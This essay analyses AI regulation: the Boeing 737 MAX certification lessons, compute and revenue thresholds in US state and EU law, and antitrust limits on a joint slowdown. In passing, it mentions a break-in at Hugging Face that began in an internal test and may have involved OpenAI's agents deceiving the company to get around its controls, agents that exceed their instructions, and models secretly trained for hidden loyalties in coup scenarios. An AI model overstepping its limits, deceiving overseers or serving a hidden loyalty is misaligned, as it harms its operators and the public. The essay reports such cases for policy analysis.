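Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Official inquiries examined why neither Boeing nor its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had dealt with the danger before the aircraft entered service.

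The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying an aircraft on its behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen staff. The arrangement gives the regulator access to expertise it could never afford, but those employees' pay and careers depend on a company that wants the aircraft approved.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. A September 2020 report by the Democratic majority on the US House transportation committee described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond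 to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees with a duty to represent the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

The same investigation cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who represented the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress tightened the rules in December 2020, but an expert panel it required reported in February 2024 that Boeing's senior managers and other staff had very different views of the company's safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the certification unit to protect its members from interference, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate against them.

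Many people trace these failures to Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, a rival aircraft maker. They say McDonnell Douglas executives brought a preference for cost-cutting that displaced Boeing's engineering culture. The House investigation found heavy pressure to cut costs and keep to schedule, which is consistent with part of this account. But none of the three inquiries was designed to compare Boeing before and after the merger, and none made the merger a main finding.

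Other explanations are also plausible. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, 14 years after the merger, when its only large rival, Airbus, was winning orders for a more fuel-efficient aircraft. By then the FAA had also delegated more certification work to manufacturers. Establishing the merger's effect would require evidence such as comparable staff surveys from before and after 1997. Without such evidence, Boeing is a weak basis for predicting what will happen to an AI developer that joins a larger company.

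Boeing is a better precedent for what can happen when a regulator relies on a company's own staff. AI developers don't have employees who certify models on a government's behalf, because most governments don't certify frontier models. But officials and outside evaluators depend on developers for access, computing power and explanations of what the tests mean. If governments begin to license models, they will be tempted to delegate much of the checking, as the FAA did. The 2016 survey suggests a cheap safeguard, an anonymous annual survey asking the people who do the checking whether anyone has pressured them.

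The case also shows that a government can take a very large company's main product out of service. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019, after several other countries had grounded it. Meanwhile, airlines could keep flying older aircraft, including earlier 737s. A regulator could similarly withdraw one dangerous AI model while its predecessors stayed in service. This would be much less disruptive than closing the developer, but the regulator would have to act before customers abandoned the older models.

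### Accidents that nobody has to count

All this evidence relies on records that companies would probably not have published by choice.

| Industry | What companies must report | What researchers can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the US | Emergency shutdowns, normally within four hours | Hours of operation |
| Aviation in the US | Accidents that involve death, serious injury or substantial damage, immediately | Flights or hours flown |
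| The largest US banks | Operational losses, in confidence | Assets |
| AI | Some of the most serious incidents, in places such as the EU and California | No agreed measure of use |

AI has no unit of use equivalent to a reactor's operating hours. A request to a chatbot and a week of work by an agent could each count as one use, though the agent has far more opportunities to do harm. Public incident counts also reflect press coverage, so a study like Rose's would mostly measure how famous each developer was.

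Better records would help compare developers on frequent, moderate failures, such as agents that exceed their instructions. They wouldn't show which developer is most likely to cause a catastrophe, because even nuclear power, with thousands of reactor-years, has had too few disasters to compare operators by size. The older industries also give no reason to expect size to affect every kind of moderate failure in the same way. A large developer could, for example, prevent more outages than a small one and still mistreat more of its users.

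The banking data would be a good model for AI. Large banks have to report three dates for each loss: when the event began, when the bank discovered it and when the loss entered its accounts. If every AI developer reported the first two dates, researchers could see whether large developers take longer to notice their own failures. For Anthropic's false police tip, the gap between those dates would be 72 days, but there is no figure from a smaller developer to compare it with.

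## Legal duties that begin at a certain size

The banks in that study had to report their losses because each held at least $50 billion in assets. Laws on frontier AI now set similar thresholds. Some are based on the model, usually on how many calculations went into training it, and others on the company, for example on its revenue or research spending.

Legal thresholds use training compute and revenue as proxies for danger, which is harder to measure. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that training compute is appealing because it correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type, it is fairly easy to verify, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Revenue is even easier to check, but it indicates which developers can afford to comply rather than which models are dangerous.

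### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, sets thresholds for both training compute and revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and a frontier developer as any company that trains one or starts to. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner.

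New York's RAISE Act originally combined the 10^26 threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced that test with California's. The amended law, set out in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Duty in both states | Who has it |
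|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | All frontier developers |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large ones only |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model | Large ones only |
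| Send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large ones only |

New York also requires large frontier developers to file a statement identifying their main owners. They must renew it every two years and whenever a frontier model gets a new owner. After an acquisition, the state would therefore know which company to contact about a dangerous model. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It goes further than New York's by requiring independent audits of developers' safety practices (Dunne, 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*).

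Laws in California and New York make a developer's promises enforceable but let the developer decide how strict those promises are. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Either law would therefore have allowed the retreat from earlier pledges to pause.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, because most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or injuries, so it would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's lawsuit over the break-in alleges more broadly that OpenAI misled and endangered the public, according to *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

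The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The main penalty clauses in both laws apply only to large frontier developers, so a small frontier developer must report an incident but would not face these fines for failing to do so.

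### The European Union's lower line

The EU's AI Act bases its threshold on the model alone. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company earned revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate for a full year, 3% would be about $2 billion.

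The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the European rules cover more models and more kinds of risk and harm than any current state law.

In the EU, AI companies of every size have to comply, but size affects how they do it. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, allows simpler methods for small and medium-sized companies and suggests excusing them from some reporting. They can also ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside evaluation. The EU usually defines such a company as one with fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in yearly sales or no more than €43 million in assets. These figures include the staff and sales of a controlling owner, so a start-up normally loses the concessions when a large company buys it.

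### Federal efforts to override the states

President Trump has opposed state AI laws but hasn't overturned these. CSIS reports that a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" rules. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so developers must still comply with SB 53 unless a court or Congress intervenes.

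In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill to set a federal standard for AI regulation. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October. Under its own terms, SB 53 would not apply to anything such a law preempted.

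### Three developers

Anthropic, Moonshot and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor that SpaceX bought in August 2026, fall on different sides of these lines.

| | Anthropic | Moonshot, with Kimi K2.5 | Anysphere, with Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations used in training | Not public | About 6 × 10^24 | About 4 × 10^25 |
| California and New York | Large frontier developer | Not covered by this model | Not covered by this model |
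| EU presumption of systemic risk | Almost certainly | No | Yes, if the model is general-purpose |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 alone was $1.382 billion, well above the American annual revenue threshold. It published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so it evidently considers itself covered by the law.

Training Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of the computing power that would make it a frontier model under California law, so Moonshot's revenue doesn't affect whether the law's frontier-model duties apply to it. Yet the model was capable enough for Cursor to choose it as the base for its own flagship model.

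The figure for Composer 2.5 comes from Cursor's estimate that its own training made up 85% of the total. If Kimi's 6 × 10^24 calculations were the other 15%, the total was about 4 × 10^25. Cursor's next model, which it is training with SpaceXAI, is due to use ten times as much computing. That would put it above 10^26 calculations, and the American duties begin when a developer starts training a model of that size.

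Anysphere's revenue would then matter. Its annualised revenue rose from about $100 million in January 2025 to more than $1 billion in November, so its total for that calendar year could have been above or below $500 million. Adding SpaceX's revenue of many billions of dollars puts the combined total well above $500 million.

The effect of counting affiliates' revenue is clearer for the hypothetical developer with $200 million in yearly revenue. If it trained a frontier model while independent, it would have only the lighter duties. If SpaceX then bought it, it would need a safety framework and regular risk summaries, even if nothing in its laboratory had changed. The heavier duties might not begin until the following January, because the law doesn't make clear whether a buyer's revenue from before the purchase counts.

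### Splitting a company or staying below a line

A developer can't get under the revenue threshold by moving its sales into a subsidiary, because the law combines their revenue. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates could include major investors, but an investor counts only if it controls the developer. A start-up would probably keep the lighter duties if it had a rich minority investor, or if it had licensed its technology to a large company and lost its staff to that company.

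Splitting the computing between affiliates might be a better way to avoid these duties. Both laws add up affiliates' revenue, but neither has a similar rule for their computing. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a sister company adds another 4 × 10^25. The finished model is over the threshold, but neither company used that much computing itself, and the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing that "the person" used. New York's definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert", which should prevent this, but California's act has no such definition.

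The same uncertainty affects companies that build on open-weight models. Curl (2025) writes in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that SB 53 seems to count the computing used to train the base model. Airbnb could then become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a large enough model for customer service. If that computing doesn't count, a company could offer a near-frontier product with few duties. Curl suggests counting all the computing but covering only companies with a substantial AI business. Officials would still struggle to apply the test when the original developer hasn't disclosed how much computing it used, as with Alibaba's Qwen.

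Distillation is another way to avoid duties that begin at a size threshold. A developer could train a large model, keep it internal and sell a smaller one trained to imitate it. The developer would still need a framework for the large model, but wouldn't need a release report for the smaller one. A company that distilled someone else's model could avoid both requirements.

A revenue threshold also misses developers that have money but few sales. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If it trained a frontier model while its revenue was still that low, it would have only the lighter duties. Fast growth creates a similar gap, because the law uses the previous year's revenue. A developer that grew twelvefold, as Anthropic's quarterly revenue did, could go from $400 million to $4.8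 billion in a year before the heavier duties began.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

A spending threshold would cover such companies sooner. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of a law covering any developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a year on research into general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier.

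They argue in part that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved largely by reasoning for longer before it answered. Its small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. Lawmakers also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing used to generate training data, and each decision gives developers another way to stay just below the threshold.

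Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that don't come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a research secret, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. The Hugging Face break-in supports their argument. It began in an internal test, so a law that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered it.

Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. A developer could report major new capabilities at regular intervals, however often it updated its products. This would suit Cursor, which has released several versions of Composer in a single day. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if the bank's processes fail, whereas a medicine rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.

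The main weakness of their proposal is that it misses capable models from small firms. They concede that it might not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread well behind the frontier, and that they have no "very good answer" for regulating those models. In that case, they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. California's legislature also acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

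Regulating only the largest developers can still help with this danger if small firms reach the same capabilities later, because the large developers' reports would give governments early warning. But the warning would be useful only if officials could extend some duties to small developers in time. The EU can do this by designating individual models, while California would have to pass a new law. According to the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page of the California Department of Technology, the department must review the act's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

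### Whether compliance costs protect large developers

Rules with fixed costs usually favour large companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied websites' use of outside technology suppliers after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers, and concentration among the suppliers had risen by 17%. The GDPR applies to small companies as well as large ones, so this finding is more a reason for caution about uniform rules than about laws that apply only to companies with high revenue.

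Nobody seems to have measured what SB 53 costs developers. If the heavier duties cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.4% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million line and about 0.003% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. For the invented developer with $200 million, it would be 1% if that developer weren't exempt. The extra cost may be even lower for the leading developers, since most of them had published frameworks before the law required it.

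A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog warns of a much higher cost, arguing that developers can't afford to train separate models for different states. This objection could be serious if states set conflicting rules for how models behave, but it is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mainly require developers to publish and report information.

A size threshold can also discourage companies from growing. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found an unusually large number of companies just below that size. The incentive to stay small should be weaker for AI developers. At a profit margin of 20%, a developer could cover a $2 million compliance cost with $10 million in extra sales, so only developers within about 2% of the revenue threshold would have a financial reason to stay below it. Mandatory audits like those in Illinois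 could cost more and widen that range.

Exempting small developers protects competition but leaves some capable models with less scrutiny. From January 2027, New York will charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering its law. A state could use a similar charge to pay for tests of small developers' most capable models, so that those developers wouldn't bear the fixed cost.

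## Competition policy: mergers, break-ups and agreements on safety

The state and European laws on frontier AI impose duties on developers of a certain size. Competition law can change how large developers are, because it lets authorities block acquisitions or break companies up. It also limits agreements between rivals, even those meant to improve safety.

Competition law protects rivalry between companies, which usually gives customers lower prices, better products and more choice. Safety can count as part of a product's quality, so an authority could object to a merger between two developers that had competed to offer the safer model. A small chance of great harm is much harder to weigh. Suppose a merger would cost each of 100 million subscribers $1 more a month, or $1.2 billion a year in total, but would lower the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The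 expected benefit is $10 billion a year, so the merger looks worthwhile. If it lowers the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, the expected benefit is $1 billion a year and the merger looks like a mistake. Nobody can measure the chance that finely, and most of the victims wouldn't be customers. American courts have held since a 1963 banking case that wider benefits to society can't justify an anticompetitive merger.

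### Blocking mergers or attaching conditions

American authorities can ask a court to block a purchase that may substantially lessen competition, but they often accept conditions instead. People who want stricter merger control usually aim to keep start-ups independent of the largest technology companies. Independence would improve safety only if the start-ups were more careful, or easier to check, than they would be inside a larger company. The evidence is mixed. SpaceX hadn't repaired xAI's safety record within four months of buying it, while Verizon greatly tightened security at Yahoo after buying it.

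A competition authority could fix some of the problems that deals create by attaching conditions to them. It could make a buyer cover its new subsidiary's debts to people harmed by the subsidiary's models, or keep the safety records and the staff who understand them for several years. In a licensing-and-hiring deal, it could make the large company warn the start-up about any flaw it finds in the technology. But an authority can normally impose only conditions that repair the damage to competition, and these wouldn't.

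Other laws give governments wider powers. Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act, ministers can block the purchase of an AI company or attach conditions to it, even if the buyer is British. They could use this power if the buyer's weak security made a dangerous model easier to steal, but probably not if the buyer's chatbots treated teenagers badly.

In 2008 the British government also let Lloyds, a large bank, buy its failing rival HBOS despite the competition authority's concerns, because it feared for financial stability. The purchase may have helped prevent a collapse. But the two banks still needed about £20 billion of public money, and the European Commission later made the combined bank sell more than 600 branches. A government deciding whether to let a careful AI developer absorb a reckless one could face a similar choice between leaving an immediate danger in place and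 creating a larger company that is harder to let fail.

Customers can themselves challenge the terms of a partnership. *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), a complaint by ChatGPT subscribers, alleges that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI restrained OpenAI as a competitor and inflated ChatGPT's prices. A win for the subscribers could make cloud companies more careful about restricting the developers they invest in. It wouldn't settle who is responsible for a model's safety, because the complaint is about prices.

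Merger control also does nothing about companies that grow without buying rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic became large mainly by raising money and winning customers. Blocking a sale can also make a start-up less safe if it has no other source of money, just as airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents.

### Separating cloud businesses from model businesses

A government could go further and make a company such as Google run its AI laboratory separately from its cloud business, or sell one of them. Vipra and Korinek worry that a dominant developer could extend its power into the businesses that depend on its models, and want regulators to watch companies that combine several stages of production. The safety argument for separation is that a company with many businesses is hard to check. An independent Google DeepMind would have its own accounts and board and, if it sold shares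 to the public, a filing like Anthropic's.

After a judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, the US Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. In March 2025 the department dropped that request, partly because a forced sale might have unintended consequences, and asked only for advance notice of new investments.

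The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* makes a related objection, that break-ups could disrupt systems or oversight processes that matter to national security. Separating DeepMind from Google would not change the number of competing developers, and DeepMind would have to rebuild or buy the protection that Google's security teams now give its models. It would also lose the profits from search, so it might have to release products sooner to pay for its computing.

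Splitting one laboratory into two competing developers would be riskier. Both would probably start with copies of the same AI model, and a race between equals is the most dangerous kind in the analysis by Armstrong and his co-authors. Thieves could also steal the model from either company.

Banking regulation offers a milder alternative to a break-up. Since 2019, Britain has required its largest banks to keep their ordinary banking in a separate legal entity with its own board and capital. A similar rule could require an AI laboratory inside a conglomerate to have its own accounts, a named person with the power to stop a release, and enough money set aside to pay for harm. This would make the laboratory easier to check without making it poorer, although its parent company could still press it to hurry.

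### Regulating a few developers like utilities

Vipra and Korinek think the market for the most capable models tends towards a natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Breaking up such a company would waste money, and rivals might not survive anyway. They instead propose treating leading developers somewhat like electricity companies. Regulators would watch prices, require fair access and set standards for quality, including safety, privacy and reliability. Competition authorities would also make sure newcomers could challenge the leaders.

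The proposal assumes that leading developers have so much market power that customers can't discipline them by leaving, and that a regulator can understand them. The first assumption is less certain than it was in 2023, when Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear market leader. Anthropic has since overtaken it in revenue, so a leader can lose its place. But there are still few companies at the frontier, and a newcomer would need billions of dollars to join them.

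Regulation can reduce the reward for winning a race by limiting what the winner may charge. It can also let developers pass the cost of safety work on to customers, so they have less reason to cut that work. But many utilities earn a permitted return on what they invest, and economists have known since the 1960s that this can lead them to build too much. If a regulator allowed an AI developer a 10% return and raising the money cost 8%, every $10 billion data centre would add $200 million a year to profits. The extra building could mean more computing power for training and a faster race.

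Requiring fair access could also conflict with safety. An electricity company generally has to serve anyone who pays, but a developer may have good reason to offer a model with strong hacking skills only to vetted customers. A regulator would have to allow refusals on safety grounds and check that the developer wasn't using them to keep out competitors.

Vipra and Korinek themselves warn that a concentrated market risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Utility status might protect the developers more than the public unless the regulator had its own experts and access to unreleased models.

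### A single national or allied project

The most drastic option is to combine the leading developers in one project, run by a government or a group of allies. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposed an international body that would be the only one allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Others want a single project to speed up development. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project.

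Hadshar and Davidson, of the research group Forethought, considered three effects in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024):

- **Racing.** Western companies would stop racing each other, and the project could spend some of its lead on safety. But it might also have more computing power than any one company, and China might speed up in response.
- **Security.** One project is easier to guard than several, and a government could help protect it. It would also be a more attractive target.
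- **Power.** Whoever controlled the project would have no domestic rival with similar AI.

They were unsure how a single project would affect racing and security overall, but thought the concentration of power was harmful enough to make it a bad idea on balance. They also thought it more useful to work on good rules for either outcome than to push for one project.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains that people who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and these can refuse. Advanced AI could replace many of them, so a leader with exclusive access to it, or with models secretly trained to be loyal, might need very few accomplices. If there were several developers, experts at one could examine another's models for hidden loyalties, and no single leader would control all the best AI.

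A single AI project could be easy for a few officials to inspect while remaining closed to legislators, independent evaluators and the public. The Manhattan Project's secrecy limited congressional oversight but did not stop Soviet spies from obtaining much of the bomb's design. Harry Truman, who led a Senate committee investigating wartime spending, agreed in 1943 not to look into one of the project's plants. He learned the project's details only after becoming president in April 1945.

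The project would be safer only if its managers were careful and its size didn't keep them from noticing problems. The Hugging Face break-in is a reason to doubt the second condition. Merging several companies, each with thousands of people, would also create more handovers where a warning could get lost, at least in the first years.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Developers could instead remain separate and agree to slow down together. In Gan's model, a common limit on research lowers the risk far more than one developer's restraint does. But Gan sets that limit at the level that is best for the developers as a group, without counting the benefits that customers would lose. A cartel, a group of rivals that agree not to compete so that they can raise their joint profits, would make the same calculation. A judge could therefore see a pause as a clear violation of competition law, even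 if it would be good for the world.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how American antitrust law applies to a joint pause. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. An agreement to limit output is one of the clearest examples, and a joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

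Even under the rule of reason, a safety defence might fail. In 1978 an engineers' society argued before the Supreme Court that it had to ban its members from bidding against each other on price, because cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a judge might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to test that defence.

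The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Alaga and Schuett, two AI governance researchers, have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear of the result and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. Felstead considers several versions. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger a pause, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still limits another's output. A formal agreement among the developers carries the most risk. Commitments, notifications and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also prove that an agreement exists.

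A developer that says it supports a rule for safety reasons is also more believable if the rule would make it lose its lead. A limit on everyone's rate of progress preserves the current ranking, so the leader gives up little and gains protection from rivals. Alaga and Schuett's scheme, by contrast, would usually stop the leader first, while developers with weaker models kept working and caught up.

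Developers may also be able to slow down without an agreement, each making its own decision, as the two rivals in Fudenberg and Koh's model sometimes do. The law generally allows competitors to watch and copy each other, but public promises to slow down if others do could look like an offer and its acceptance.

### What rivals can share

Roughly speaking, competition law lets developers help each other build safer models, but not decide together which models to build or when to release them. In the table below, the assessments of pauses follow Felstead, and the others apply ordinary American antitrust principles.

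| What the developers do | What each can still decide alone | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share a test for help with biological weapons | Whether to use it, and what to release | Low |
| Warn each other about attacks or flaws | How to respond | Low, if they leave out prices and release plans |
| Write a shared minimum standard for testing | Whether to adopt it or exceed it | Moderate; depends on who writes it and how they enforce it |
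| Let a common auditor trigger pauses | Less, because a rival's test result can stop its work | High |
| Sign an agreement to stop training or releases | Very little | Highest |

The middle row covers many difficult cases. A standard that calls for eight weeks of outside testing will delay some releases, but it has a safety purpose, and a company that finishes its model early can start testing early. A rule that nobody may release a new model before June would have no safety purpose if some of the models were already known to be safe.

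Shared standards can also reduce safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after finding that they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, even though they had the technology. AI developers could do the same by agreeing on a test that all of them could pass and discouraging anyone from doing more. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the Commission looks more favourably on shared environmental standards if companies can choose whether to join and remain free to set stricter standards for themselves. The same conditions would be a useful safeguard for shared standards on AI safety.

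Evaluators who work inside AI developers need similar limits. METR has worked inside several competing developers, so it could tell each of them what the others plan to release. Publishing its findings would help the public without creating a private channel between rivals.

### The request for a waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step would include limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and he acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging". He wrote that the government wouldn't have to take part in the companies' talks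 but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Sam Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent requirements but said OpenAI did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin work. The two positions are compatible if they concern different work. OpenAI can let in outside evaluators or publish its safety tests without anyone's permission, but an agreement among developers to limit the speed of progress probably does need protection from antitrust law.

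Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, reducing the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent subscribers across the country. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

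The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their difficulty is that rivals can agree that a slowdown would be good without agreeing to slow down. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that, to begin such a case, plaintiffs must plausibly allege an actual agreement and not just similar behaviour. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month may do little to help them, because the company cited its own test results and released a successor in November.

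The case was less than three months old in early December. The first major hurdle in such a lawsuit is usually a motion to dismiss, which requires a judge to decide whether the allegations would be a violation if true. The judge would have to approve the nationwide class separately.

Successful plaintiffs in American antitrust cases can collect three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less, they lose $120 million in a year and the companies owe $360 million. Anthropic alone earned that much every two days in the third quarter. Business customers pay far more and could also sue, so the total might be much larger. Still, the threat of damages is probably more frightening to a small developer that wants to join a safety agreement than to the companies in this case.

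Critics also doubt the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its leader proposed a slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse". The request is also broader than Amodei's essay suggested. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means building barriers that protect established companies from newcomers.

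According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. In Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior American official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed collaborations before judging them.

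### Guidance, a limited defence or a legal speed limit

Most antitrust experts asked by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes one who warned of a "long history" of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another thought technology would soon make any rules Congress wrote obsolete, whereas agencies can easily change or withdraw guidance. A third wanted to go further than either option and regulate AI directly, because developers had shown that their own incentives weren't enough.

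There is little current guidance on cooperation between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained that the previous administration had withdrawn the main guidelines, issued in 2000, without replacing them. The Justice Department and the FTC were working on new ones in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Meanwhile, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers already have more room to work together than the debate suggests.

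Guidance works well for exchanging tests and warnings, where the legal risk is already low and companies mainly want reassurance. It would help less with a joint pause, because a business review letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs. Such a letter wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit, and Felstead notes that state attorneys general can also bring their own cases.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill in July that would give developers more protection. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary by Senator Schiff's office, describes a defence for developers that work together in good faith and solely to address certain AI security risks, such as foreign companies distilling American models. They could still be sued but could use the defence in court. PRIA's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and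 Security Risks Act*, a summary by a policy-tracking service, adds that the bill covers "limited delays or restrictions", requires written notice to the Justice Department, and lets courts stop conduct that harms competition or makes AI less secure.

Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support the bill because they think legal uncertainty deters legitimate cooperation. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued in a statement published by Senator Banks's office (2026) that once companies can share threats without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". The bill could therefore make developers easier to check as well as more willing to cooperate. Its main danger is that companies could label ordinary competition a "security risk". A developer that distils rivals' models may be stealing from them, undercutting their prices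 or both, and the companies that jointly decide to cut it off would be the ones losing customers to it.

In September, Gold reported that senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Using that bill might be quick, but it would give legislators less chance to examine a change that affects the whole industry.

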